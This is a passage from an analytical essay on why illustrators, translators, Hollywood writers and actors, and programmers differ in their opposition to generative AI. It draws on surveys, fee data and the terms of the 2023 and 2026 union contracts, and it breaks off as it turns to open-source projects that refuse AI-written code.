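American arts graduates are also more divided than the 378 professionals. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 of them in 2025. About 90% were sceptical of AI output, citing concerns including copyright and the environment, but about half already used AI at work, according to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026). The sample covers many creative fields, and Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating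 a divide among creatives?* notes that illustrators were warier than the others. Part of the gap between this survey and the one by Jiang and colleagues therefore probably reflects a real difference between fields. Scepticism is also much milder than strong dislike.

The rest of the gap may come from who answered. The 378 volunteered for an unpaid survey about AI's effects on their workplaces, which people with a grievance had more reason to complete. Most came through the social network of the first author, a professional illustrator, and people in a network often share opinions. If 70% of all professional visual artists strongly disliked generative AI, they would have to be about five times as likely to respond as other artists to make up 92% of the sample. If only half did, they would have to be eleven or twelve times as likely. Selection could thus have exaggerated the figure by a fairly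 large amount, but it is hard to believe that it turned a minority view into 92%.

The sample was also unusual in that about two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+, a quarter as disabled and 19% as transgender. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of 15 queer artists, cites evidence that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans view AI much more negatively than members of dominant social groups do. This can't fully explain the result, because even if every LGBTQ+ respondent strongly disliked AI, about three-quarters of the others must have too for the total to reach 92%.

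The Chinese study has the opposite bias, because people who signed up in 2021 for five years of questions about AI were probably curious about it. The 13 who stayed also can't represent Chinese painters in general. But the study does show that intense hostility among artists can fade within two years, which a single survey can't show.

If resentment over effort drives opposition to AI, artists with more training should be more opposed, but the evidence is mixed. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that established creatives exclude AI from parts of their work while newcomers use it more broadly, although Adobe sells AI tools. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, however, artists under 30 were more likely than older artists to call AI a threat. Among the Chinese painters, the professionals ended up more positive about AI than the hobbyists, perhaps because their jobs had forced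 them to use it.

### Pictures for people who cannot draw

Defenders of image generators reply that the need for training kept people out. Someone who has no time to learn, or whose hands shake too much to hold a pencil, can now make a picture of what he imagines. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), a review of online media coverage, found that the dominant story presents the removal of skill as "democratising creativity," and criticised this story as a way of asserting power over the creative economy. But the tools can help people who were kept out. The artist Cosmo Wenman, for instance, worked with three blind researchers to make images in Midjourney, and thought that the technology could "enhance agency."

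This argument directly challenges the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills, because the same change that harms the illustrator helps the newcomer. Fewer than 0.5% of existing creators on Pixiv adopted AI, so Kim, Jin and Lee suggest that the main beneficiaries may be new entrants rather than artists already on the platform.

Some artists answer that typing a prompt gives people access to pictures, not to art. Kole says that when people draw, "each mark is made with an intention." *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024), a study of novice artists, found that those who rejected AI thought it was too easy and that the results did not embody their own effort and ideas. This is a fair point about what it takes to be an artist, but it has much less force against someone who just wants a picture for a birthday invitation, or who could not draw however hard he tried.

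Artists also object that image generators depend on other people's unpaid work. The artist David O'Reilly wrote that paying for DALL-E benefits a technology company "on the back of a century of human effort." A generator trained only on licensed pictures would meet this objection, but it would still let untrained people make images, so illustrators would still lose their advantage. An illustrator who then wanted to restrict the generator would have to argue that other people should go without it to protect the market value of her training. That argument is much harder to defend than a demand for permission, which may be one reason why artists so often talk about theft.

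A third reply is that image generators may close a career to some of the people they are supposed to help. Jiang and colleagues point out that art is often done outside salaried, in-person jobs, so it may be more open to disabled people and to those who face discrimination from employers. Losing that work could leave them with few alternatives. But a survey of professional artists leaves out disabled people who could never draw for a living, and what they gain from image generators also counts.

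## Translators and machine translation

Translators faced software that could do much of their work about six years before illustrators did. Google rebuilt Google Translate around a neural network in 2016, and its translations improved rapidly, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). Generative AI followed in late 2022. Translators have therefore had ten years to get used to the technology or to oppose it.

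Many translators know machine translation mainly through post-editing, in which a person is paid to correct a machine's translation. Companies have long bought post-editing for manuals and other everyday texts. Book publishers in Germany are now trying it on literary work, according to *Achtung, Übersetzungslektor*innen* (2025), a notice from VFLL, the German association of freelance editors.

### How a translation becomes a correction job

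The publisher first runs the book through a translation system, then looks for a freelancer to correct the result. Because a draft exists, the publisher offers the job at copyediting rates. German publishers usually pay about four times as much per page for translating a book as for copyediting the translation. But a post-editor has to check every sentence against the original, and VFLL thinks the effort is closer to translating than to copyediting. It fears that editors who don't know how post-editing differs from copyediting will accept the lower rate and that publishers will come to expect it. According to Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators*, clients often also use the corrections to train the machine, which may reduce the need for post-editors.

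Translators in Germany have reported offers of two to eight euros a page for post-editing. In a fee survey by the German literary translators' association, VdÜ (2016), publishers paid an average of €18.53 for translating a page of medium difficulty. The table shows how quickly a translator who needs an hour to translate such a page would have to post-edit one to earn the same amount per hour.

| Post-editing fee per page | Share of the translation fee | Time per page that keeps her hourly pay the same |
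|---|---|---|
| €8.00 | 43% | 26 minutes |
| €4.63 | 25% | 15 minutes |
| €2.00 | 11% | 6½ minutes |

If the machine's draft cut a translator's time in half, she would earn €16 an hour at the highest fee and €4 at the lowest. Post-editing raises her hourly pay only if the machine saves a larger share of her time than the publisher cuts from her fee.

Post-editing can also remove the extra pay translators get for being able to translate difficult books. In 2016 publishers paid €21.48 a page for hard translations, 31% more than the €16.43 they paid for easy ones. A publisher that pays one copyediting rate for everything removes that difference. German copyright law also protects literary translations, so translators are entitled to a share of a successful book's earnings and to royalties from VG Wort, a society that collects them for authors. A publisher that treats post-editing as copyediting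 avoids paying either.

Translators had reason to feel underpaid before AI became a concern. VdÜ (2026) reports that the average fee per page rose by 2.9% between 2020 and 2023 while prices rose by nearly 17%, a fall of about 12% in real terms. Many publishers also pay less than the rates they agreed with translators in 2014. A translator who says in a survey that her pay is unfair may therefore have thought so for years, regardless of her view of AI.

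### Lost work and mixed feelings

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators, 36% had lost work to it, 43% had lost income and 77% expected it to reduce their future income. At least 7% must therefore have lost income without losing work, presumably because rates fell. Marco Trombetti, who runs the translation company Translated, told The Next Web that all its customers who use machine translation on a large scale were also spending more on human translators. Translated sells both services, but his claim is compatible with the survey if the extra money goes to post-editing or to a few specialists.

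The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) covers freelancers, companies and universities every year. Its 2024 edition, which 919 freelancers in 49 countries answered, was the first to record an overall fall in both their activity and their prices. In 2025 most respondents blamed AI and machine translation for lowering rates and quality and driving professionals away, according to ELIA (2025), an association of language companies. Language professionals who worked for translation buyers were more neutral. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the 2026 edition's description of an industry moving from "pure production" to a wider range of services, amid "widespread concerns".

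For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators at the end of 2025. They invited all of the roughly 2,750 members, and 307 answered a question about how they felt about the use of AI in their profession. The most common answer was mixed feelings (44%), while just over a quarter felt positive and just over a fifth felt negative. Of the 186 who gave their experience, 79% had worked as translators for more than ten years.

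By contrast, 99% of visual artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues disliked generative AI. If years of training were enough to make people hostile, Quebec's translators should be hostile too. Recruitment probably explains part of the gap, because Bowker and Rodrigues wrote to a whole professional body while most of the artists came through one illustrator's social network. The Quebec survey also asked about older neural systems and generative AI together, so a translator who likes one and hates the other might well report mixed feelings. Some of the most hostile translators may also have already left the profession. Of the 197 respondents who answered a question about leaving because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and 17.8% were undecided.

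Some veterans have also become less willing to train newcomers. Among the 48 respondents who could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing because of AI and 10 were less willing. The published results don't include their reasons, which might include a lack of work or doubts about encouraging anyone to enter the trade.

In August and September 2024, a team led by Akiko Sakamoto surveyed 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) about their working lives. According to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), they were moderately satisfied overall, and 66% intended to stay in the profession for at least five years, but only a quarter felt that their pay was fair for their experience. The question about fair pay is closer to the effort grievance than anything in the national polls, because it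 compares people's reward with what they have built up over the years. But it doesn't mention AI, and the German figures show that translators' pay can fall without AI.

Bowker and Rodrigues report that post-editing machine translation made up an average of 23.5% of the work of respondents to the British survey. Those who did more of it thought their pay less fair and felt less engaged with the companies that hired them. Post-editing may well cause the sense of unfairness. But translators who worked more with direct clients also reported fairer pay, so those who rely on agencies may simply get both more post-editing and worse terms.

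Objections to post-editing concern the loss of meaningful work as well as pay. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, 57% of respondents refused such work because they found it dull or badly paid. Förster, in *The book sector is under pressure*, warns that post-editing would reduce literary translation to a series of repetitive operations, something like factory work.

### Whose professional identity suffers

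Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese, in spring 2025 to study how using generative AI affects translators' view of themselves. AI had done little to disturb the professional identity of 26, while 10 felt it had eroded theirs. The other five wanted to redefine the profession around skill with AI. The 10 included novices and people with more than 20 years' experience, and they complained that fluent machine output left less use for their skills and reduced their pride and recognition. One video game translator found that someone had credited AI with his creative work. Another interviewee was paid less after telling a client that he had used AI, much like the designers in the experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues.

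Mao and Zheng then surveyed 268 translators who used generative AI. Those who were better at using it reported less job dissatisfaction and less loss of status. Experienced translators felt less threat to their status than newer ones when AI took on more of the workload, but more threat when it contributed more of the value. The effort grievance would predict this. A translator with 20 years of experience may not mind AI drafting a user manual, but she will probably mind it finding the right word for a pun.

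These effects are weak. Mao and Zheng's model accounted for 8.5% of the differences in job dissatisfaction and only 1.6% of the differences in perceived loss of status. The status questions covered the belief that AI lowers the bar for entering the industry, which is close to the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills. Translators' own use of AI may predict so little of this perceived loss because their standing depends mostly on what clients and competitors do with AI. The analysis also left out 84 people who did not use generative AI, and they probably included some of its firmest opponents.

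### Harlequin France

These complaints came together in a dispute over Harlequin France, a romance publisher owned by HarperCollins. In late 2025 its translators, some of whom had worked for it for years, learned that it was ending their contracts. From January 2026 it would send books to an agency, Fluent Planet, that used machine translation and hired freelancers to correct the output. The French literary translators' association, ATLF, and a collective called En chair et en os ("in flesh and blood") condemned the change in a joint statement. HarperCollins France replied that it was only running tests, that the agency's experienced translators used AI for part of the work, and that it needed to keep its books cheap while sales were falling.

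Payment for training data would not have addressed these translators' complaint, which was that a skilled job had become a correction job and had gone to someone else. Fear of losing income would explain their anger just as well as a belief that their years of practice deserved better. If the law restricted machine translation, readers of cheap paperbacks would have to pay more or get fewer books.

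### What translators ask for

Translators' associations have mostly asked for better terms. They want contract clauses that stop publishers from feeding a translation into an AI system, or from using a machine in place of the translator, without the translator's consent. They also want publishers to credit translators properly, a demand older than generative AI. In 2021 the translator Jennifer Croft and the novelist Mark Haddon led a campaign to put translators' names on book covers. Newer demands include public funding reserved for human translation and labels on books translated by humans.

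Of these measures, funding would do the most to preserve the value of a translator's training, because it would pay for the skill when the market would not. But it would reach few translators outside literature, since those who translate contracts or pump manuals cannot expect cultural grants. Labels would help only if enough readers were willing to pay extra for a human translation.

The associations do not reject the technology altogether. VdÜ (2025) advises its members against post-editing that they do not control, but it has publicised a workshop on "self-determined" post-editing, in which translators decide for themselves how to use the machine. The Society of Authors wanted developers to commit to consent, payment and transparency, and wanted the government to enforce this. Its chief executive at the time, Nicola Solomon, said, "No one expects generative AI to be un-invented." *Words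 That Matter* (Villareale, 2026) includes both the associations' efforts and new standards for university training in its account of the European profession's response to AI.

### Why there is no campaign for a ban

None of these surveys asked translators whether they wanted the law to restrict machine translation, and some may want a ban that their associations consider unachievable.

Still, translators' associations are unlikely to campaign for a ban, partly because many translators use the tools. In a survey of European literary translators by CEATL (2024), the federation of their associations, 44% of the 807 people who answered one question had used AI at least once to read an existing translation of their book in another language. The CIOL presentation quotes both a linguist who wants the profession to combine language skills with technological ones and a translator who says that "responsible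 use of AI in translation means do not use it." An association whose members disagree this much will find it easier to campaign for fair contracts, which help translators whether or not they use AI.

The work is also scattered. About half of the Quebec respondents were independent, and freelancers with many small clients have no single employer to strike against, unlike Hollywood writers, whose union bargains with the studios. Even agreed rates have limited force, since some German publishers pay less than the 2014 rates. The technology arrived gradually, too. A translator whose post-editing grew from a tenth of her work to a quarter, and then to half, never had a single moment to protest. Harlequin's translators did, which may be why their case drew so much attention.

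Finally, translators can respond individually. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how they were sustaining their careers, the most common answers were specialising and getting more training. Far fewer mentioned collaborating with other translators. In the terms of Adams's equity theory, most were adding to their inputs or thinking of leaving, and neither response puts pressure on the companies that make or buy machine translation. People who leave the trade also leave its associations, so those with the strongest grievance may be the least likely to campaign.

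## Hollywood writers and actors

An American film or television studio that gives a screenwriter an AI-generated script must pay her for writing a script, not the smaller fee for a rewrite. A publisher, by contrast, can pay a translator an editor's rate to correct a machine's draft. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won the screenwriters' rule in 2023 by striking for nearly five months. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was on strike for part of the same period and won rules on digital copies of its members.

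Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors were on strike from July to 9 November, a total of 118 days according to SAG-AFTRA's *Voting Open*. Both strikes were also about pay, especially from streaming, so a poll showing public support for the strikers would be weak evidence that the public agreed with their complaint about AI.

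Luckily for the Writers Guild of America (WGA), ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the guild was about to negotiate a new contract, according to its magazine Written By. The writers' and actors' unions both had members, a bargaining partner and a deadline before they had much of a complaint about generative AI. Resource mobilisation theory would predict organised opposition under these conditions, whether or not writers were angrier than illustrators.

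### What counts as writing

The WGA first proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Vice reports that the AMPTP refused and offered annual meetings about new technology. The final agreement doesn't ban AI, but it says AI cannot be a writer, so the text it generates is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce.

Writers' pay and credit depend on this definition. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the guild's eastern branch, explains that a company can't count unpublished AI text as assigned material in setting a writer's pay, or as source material in deciding her credit. It also can't use the text to deny her "separated rights", which include payments for sequels. In 2025 the minimum for writing a one-hour network drama in prime time was $46,759, and a studio can't pay less by having AI write the first draft.

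Credit also affects writers' later income from residuals, which are payments for reuse of their work. Until the 2026 contract, a writer credited only with the script of a one-hour, big-budget streaming episode earned residuals on a base of $21,058, while one also credited with the story earned them on a base of $30,398. If an AI outline could have counted as someone else's story, the writer who turned it into a script might have lost 31% of her residuals.

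Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over contains AI-generated text, as Fortune (2023) reported. This duty is only to writers, so it doesn't help viewers who want to avoid AI work. A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't make her use it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023). A writer who explained the terms to LAist said, "Every writer I know loathes it", but he defended keeping the option in case someone found a use for it.

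These terms come closer to resolving the effort grievance than anything illustrators or translators have won, because they protect both writers' pay and the standing that comes with credit. But the minimum pay is the same for a first script as for a thirtieth, so it doesn't rise with training. It also eases the fear of losing work, which makes it hard to tell whether writers cared more about that or about the effort grievance. Studios can still generate scripts, and the rules on pay and credit apply only when they hire a person to work on them.

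### Copies of real actors

With some exceptions, the actors' 2023 contract required consent and payment for digital replicas, which are copies of a real actor's voice or likeness. Fortune (2023) reported that AI was still the main source of dissent in the ratification vote. SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, with a turnout of 38.15%.

The 2026 contract closed several gaps, which Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out:

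- Producers could already alter a performance digitally without fresh consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". They now have to go by a script that the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene.
- They could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. For productions that start filming from July 2027, they will need consent.
- An actor who supplies her own replica used to negotiate the price alone. Producers must now pay at least the daily minimum, and residuals where a live performance would earn them.
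- Producers can make a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan. The contract now states that the same protections apply.

These rules address a complaint about consent, but more about the use of an actor's own face and voice than about training data. They have little to do with the effort actors put into their skills. An extra on her first day has the same right to refuse as an actor with forty years' experience, but she may be much less able to use it if refusing could cost her the job. Producers now need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it.

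Another new clause stops producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without it, a studio might have kept filming with replicas of striking actors.

### The dispute over synthetic performers

Consent rules can't protect actors from an AI-generated character whose face belongs to no real person. In 2025 Eline Van der Velden presented Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", and actors reacted angrily to talk that agents might represent the character. SAG-AFTRA said that the character relied on stolen performances, threatened actors' jobs and incomes, and was "devaluing human artistry", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. The statement combines complaints about consent and jobs with something close to the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills.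 Van der Velden hoped that people would welcome AI "as part of the wider artistic family", Fortune (2025) reported.

The 2023 contract gave SAG-AFTRA only notice and a chance to bargain when a company wanted to use a synthetic performer. In a 2024 bulletin, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*, the union told members it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. By early 2026 it wanted a stronger deterrent, known in the industry as the "Tilly tax". A producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a union fund what an actor would have earned in the role.

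Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer $1,000. Without the tax, the studio would save $9,000 by replacing the actor. With the tax, replacing her would cost $11,000, so the studio would do it only if it thought the synthetic performer was better.

According to two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the AMPTP would not consider the tax because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and dislike making rules for technology with no record of use. But SAG-AFTRA says its 2025 contract for commercials already denies advertisers any cost advantage from synthetic performers, so the idea was negotiable.

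In film and television the union accepted a looser rule. Studios state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must show that it adds this value over both a live actor and a digital replica, and must notify the union and bargain before using one. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost pay.

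Nobody defined "significant additional value", so the deterrent depends on what a studio thinks an arbitrator would decide. In the example above, a studio that expected to pay $30,000 in damages if it lost would still expect to save money by replacing the actor if it put its chance of losing below 30%. Delay adds to the cost. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which few filming schedules can easily absorb. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that case-by-case bargaining could lead to a more concrete rule in the next contract.

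The rule also doesn't count a character with a human voice as synthetic, so a studio could exploit it by hiring one voice actor and generating the rest of the performance.

### The 2026 contracts

For the writers' 2026 negotiations, more than 97% of participating guild members approved a list of demands that included expanding the existing AI protections, as TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI* reports. The guild kept the 2023 AI terms and gained only one new term, on licences for AI training.

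Both 2023 deals were weakest on AI training. The WGA only reserved the right to argue that using writers' work to train AI was unlawful, and SAG-AFTRA told members it was leaving the matter to the courts and later bargaining. The contract text published by the WGA (2026) now requires a company to notify the guild if it sells a licence to train AI on writers' work, and to meet on request to discuss it, including "remuneration, if any". The actors won almost the same clause. The clause covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems sold to the public, so it does not require a studio to tell anyone when it trains its own private model on scripts.

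The Hollywood unions won least on the demand that illustrators make most often, probably in large part because of copyright. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, so the writers can't withhold permission to use them, while an illustrator who keeps her copyright can sue.

The WGA's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which it projected would receive at least $321 million more over four years. Most minimum rates rise by about 11% over the same period, according to the WGA, compared with about 13% over less than three years under its 2023 deal. The minimums therefore protect what writers earn from their skill a little less than before, although AI is more capable now.

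Members approved both contracts by large margins. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour, or 90.38%, according to the WGA. The actors voted 91.42% in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The share of all eligible actors who voted against their contract fell from about 8% in 2023 to less than 2% in 2026.

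Crabtree-Ireland says the talks were calmer because the studios came "with a different perspective", according to AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the two contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. The site wants workers to organise against those officials, so it had reason to dislike any settlement. The votes show no widespread opposition, but four-fifths of eligible actors did not vote, and some may have abstained because they expected nothing better.

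Both contracts run until 2030, a year longer than usual. The studios proposed the longer term for stability. It is risky for the unions because a vaguely worded rule, written when synthetic performers were hypothetical, has to work for four years as the technology improves.

### Which complaint each term answers

| Term | Complaint it mainly answers | What a studio can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | Effort grievance and job fear | Generate scripts and hire fewer writers |
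| A company can't make a writer use AI | Loss of meaning | Use AI itself and give her the result |
| Consent and pay for digital replicas | Consent grievance | Copy actors who agree |
| "Significant additional value" for synthetic performers | Job fear | Use one after notice and bargaining |
| Notice of paid training licences | Consent grievance, weakly | License the work without permission |

Directors won similar terms. Their guild, the DGA, renewed a rule that a person must do directors' work. It also gained control over AI-generated footage, along with an employer-funded programme to improve members' skills.

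No term in the table depends on how long a writer or actor trained. Writers and actors may still care about training, and the unions may have left it out because a minimum that covers everyone is easier to negotiate and enforce. But a wish to keep jobs, pay and control over one's own likeness could explain nearly all of the contract terms.

### What illustrators lack

When the writers settled in 2023, Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Fortune that he hoped the deal would be a model for other creative industries. Illustrators would struggle to copy it. A single agreement with the AMPTP binds most large producers, while an illustrator may have dozens of small clients. Illustrators in the United States also usually count as independent businesses, so agreeing on minimum prices with each other could break competition law. Employees who bargain through a union are largely exempt.

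Actors can also stop production, because a film crew can't shoot a scene without its lead. By contrast, a publisher whose illustrator refuses a job can ask another one or use an image generator. The unions reinforce actors' power by forbidding members to work for companies that haven't signed their contracts. Illustrators have no comparable rule, so those who refuse low-paid work may lose it to those who accept it.

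This power depends on studios needing the strikers, a weakness illustrators have already faced. The new strike clause covers only replicas, though Crabtree-Ireland himself sees very little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. If synthetic performers became good enough to play lead roles, the unions would have to rely on the "significant additional value" rule to keep studios from filming through a strike. Bargaining may have been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI so far, as Crabtree-Ireland argued in Fortune (2026), but it could work less well as the technology improves.

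### Newcomers

Union terms can also favour people who are already established. If every writer costs at least the minimum, a studio has little reason to risk hiring an unknown one. The writers' health plan is also becoming harder for low earners to join. From July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify, up from $46,759 in 2025. Writers can keep their cover between jobs by using points. They now get the first point just by qualifying, but will have to earn at least $200,000 a year to get one. New writers are likely to lose most from both changes.

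The WGA's answer on health coverage is that a writer has to earn nearly $190,000 a year before the contributions on her pay cover the average cost of her care, so higher earners already subsidise everyone else. The pay minimums and AI rules apply to a first-time writer as much as to a famous one. The 2026 contract also extended the guarantee of a second paid stage of work after the first draft to more low-paid screenwriters. These terms help newcomers once a studio has hired them, but don't make studios more likely to hire them.

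The contracts don't bind people who want to make films without studios, so Van der Velden can keep making videos with Tilly Norwood. But a studio that wanted to cast the character in a role an actor could play would first have to justify the choice to the actors' union.

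## Programmers and coding agents

Programmers have no equivalent of the Hollywood contracts, and AI now writes much of the code they used to write by hand. Early coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while the programmer typed. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, takes an instruction in plain English, edits the files, runs the program and tries to fix whatever fails. The programmer then checks the result.

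The change was quick. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, Greif (2026) reports that the web developers in his annual survey generated 28% of their code with AI in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share who used AI "constantly" rose from 11% to 21%. CyberMaterial (2026) reports that 27% of the 7,258 people surveyed relied on AI for at least 90% of their work. People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than other programmers, but that was also true in 2025.

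Many programmers are sad about AI, but few seem to want it restricted. If people oppose AI because it is unfair to those who worked for their skills, programmers should by now be among its angriest opponents.

### What programmers mourn

In February 2026 the web developer Nolan Lawson published *We mourn our craft*, the best-known of several essays about this loss. It begins with two complaints. Lawson never agreed to let a machine "consume every blog post and piece of code I ever wrote" for someone else's profit, and he didn't ask for programming to become a kind of airport security, in which people inspect code for hidden dangers. Most of the essay is about the second complaint. He expects to miss fixing a stubborn bug at two in the morning and putting his name on something he made.

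Lawson warns older programmers who refuse to use AI that their boss will eventually ask why they earn twice as much as a younger colleague and produce a tenth of the code. This is close to the illustrator's complaint about the newcomer, except that here the boss makes the comparison and gives no weight to experience. Lawson doesn't call the boss unfair. He expects people with mortgages and families to use the tools, and says of the new world, "I also don't resist it."

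A reader replied that regulation was still possible. Lawson agreed that it might be the only thing that could stop this future, but he didn't ask for it. The reader, who had used Anthropic's models daily for six months, thought voters might turn against AI when their electricity bills doubled, and did not mention the lost value of programmers' skills.

Gergely Orosz, a former Uber engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, says more about effort. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he remembers how daunting his first university programming class was, how lost he felt in his first job, and how many years of practice he needed to get better. He feels that "something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly." This is close to the effort grievance, but Orosz doesn't say that anyone has treated him unfairly or that he deserves something in return. He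 also wonders whether directing agents on harder problems might let him feel as absorbed in his work as he used to. He sounds more sad than angry, which makes protest less likely.

The third essay, *Grief and the AI Split*, is by Les Orchard (lmorchard), a web developer who has programmed for more than 40 years. He thinks AI has exposed a difference between programmers who love making code and "make-it-go people", who care about what the program does. The two groups used to work in the same way, so they were hard to tell apart. Orchard puts himself in the second group. He had feared that he would no longer be able to judge whether code was right, but found that his decades of reviewing other people's code still helped. He mourns the open web, which he thinks AI companies threaten by training on what people shared there, and he worries about his career.

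If Orchard is right, a programmer's reasons for programming should predict hostility to AI better than years of training do. Orchard's own case fits, as does that of a 23-year-old reader of Lawson's post who writes compilers for fun and hates AI in programming, but two cases are weak evidence. Other readers had more ordinary worries, including one who mourned the craft but said he mourned "even harder for my family's future."

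### Opinion surveys

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveyed more than 49,000 people in 2025. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* (2025) reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. But the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60%, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The company blames the fall on unreliable results, and 45% of respondents were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite." Most (64%) did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68% in 2024.

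Favourable views stopped falling in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, 62% of those who answered the question viewed the use of AI at work favourably and about 21.5% unfavourably, including 7% very unfavourably. The table's usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) and, for the latest year, Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

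| Stack Overflow respondents who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Viewed AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Were happy at work | 20% | 24% | 22% |

The years in the first row are less comparable than they look. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in people's "development process" and now asks which kinds of AI they use at work. Respondents are also volunteers, and Stack Overflow reaches them mainly through its own website and mailing list. Many programmers now take simple questions to a chatbot instead of the site, so the survey may miss some of the keenest users of AI. On the other hand, only 14,428 people answered the question about their attitude to AI, and those who skipped it may have been less favourable.

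Programmers seem to like AI more as a tool than in general. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) asked 4,866 developers for their overall opinion of AI. By its counts, 50% were positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral, though the accompanying text says 42% were negative. Some of the difference from Stack Overflow's figures probably comes from who answered, but someone can also value a coding agent at work and still object to data centres, military uses or what AI has done to illustrators.

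Nearly all the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues strongly disliked generative AI, but only about 6% of the Devographics respondents chose the most negative of nine answers. Quebec's translators were about as likely to feel negative about AI as the programmers in Stack Overflow's survey, though many more of the translators had mixed feelings, an answer that Stack Overflow did not offer.

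Programmers generally view AI favourably even though many fear for their jobs. Nearly half of the web developers in Greif's survey feared that AI would displace them, and job loss was their top worry about AI, ahead of its military use and environmental impact. In the Devographics survey, 26% thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, while 50% thought it unlikely. None of these figures measures support for legal limits on AI, so the evidence that programmers don't want such limits is indirect.

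### Engineers and insurance adjusters

*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis by Chris Martin, Glassdoor's economist, of the reviews that workers post there about their employers. Across all jobs, 53% of comments about AI in 2026 were negative and 43% were positive. Software engineers' comments were positive on balance, but among insurance claims adjusters, who assess how much an insurer should pay, 98% were critical.

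This is nearly the opposite of what the effort grievance predicts, because software engineers usually have more formal education than adjusters. Fear of losing jobs fits the pattern much better. According to Claims Journal (2026), adjusters lost 13,100 jobs in a year, in an occupation that employed 65,700 people in September 2023. Job postings for adjusters were 55% below their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% for the rest of the labour market. Adjusters also complained that employers tracked their use of AI and that they had to spend 15 to 20 minutes correcting its mistakes.

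But Glassdoor comments about AI don't always show whether the worker likes it. In 44% of positive comments, workers praised the company for profiting from the AI boom, and an engineer at a chipmaker could easily write that while hating coding agents. Among negative comments, 9% complained that the employer was adopting AI too slowly. Reviewers also aren't a representative sample, because they choose to write, often when they are unhappy, and few are freelancers.

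Merchant thinks people like AI at work if they have power over when to use it and are safe from replacement or surveillance. This would explain why company leaders are the most positive. It also fits the artists and translators, who mostly have little say over what their clients do. However, power and job security usually go together, and the reviews can't show which matters more.

### Projects that refuse AI code

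Programmers have imposed some restrictions on AI themselves in open-source software, which volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use and change. The people who maintain a project decide which contributions to accept, so they can ban those made with AI without needing a law, a union or an employer's permission.

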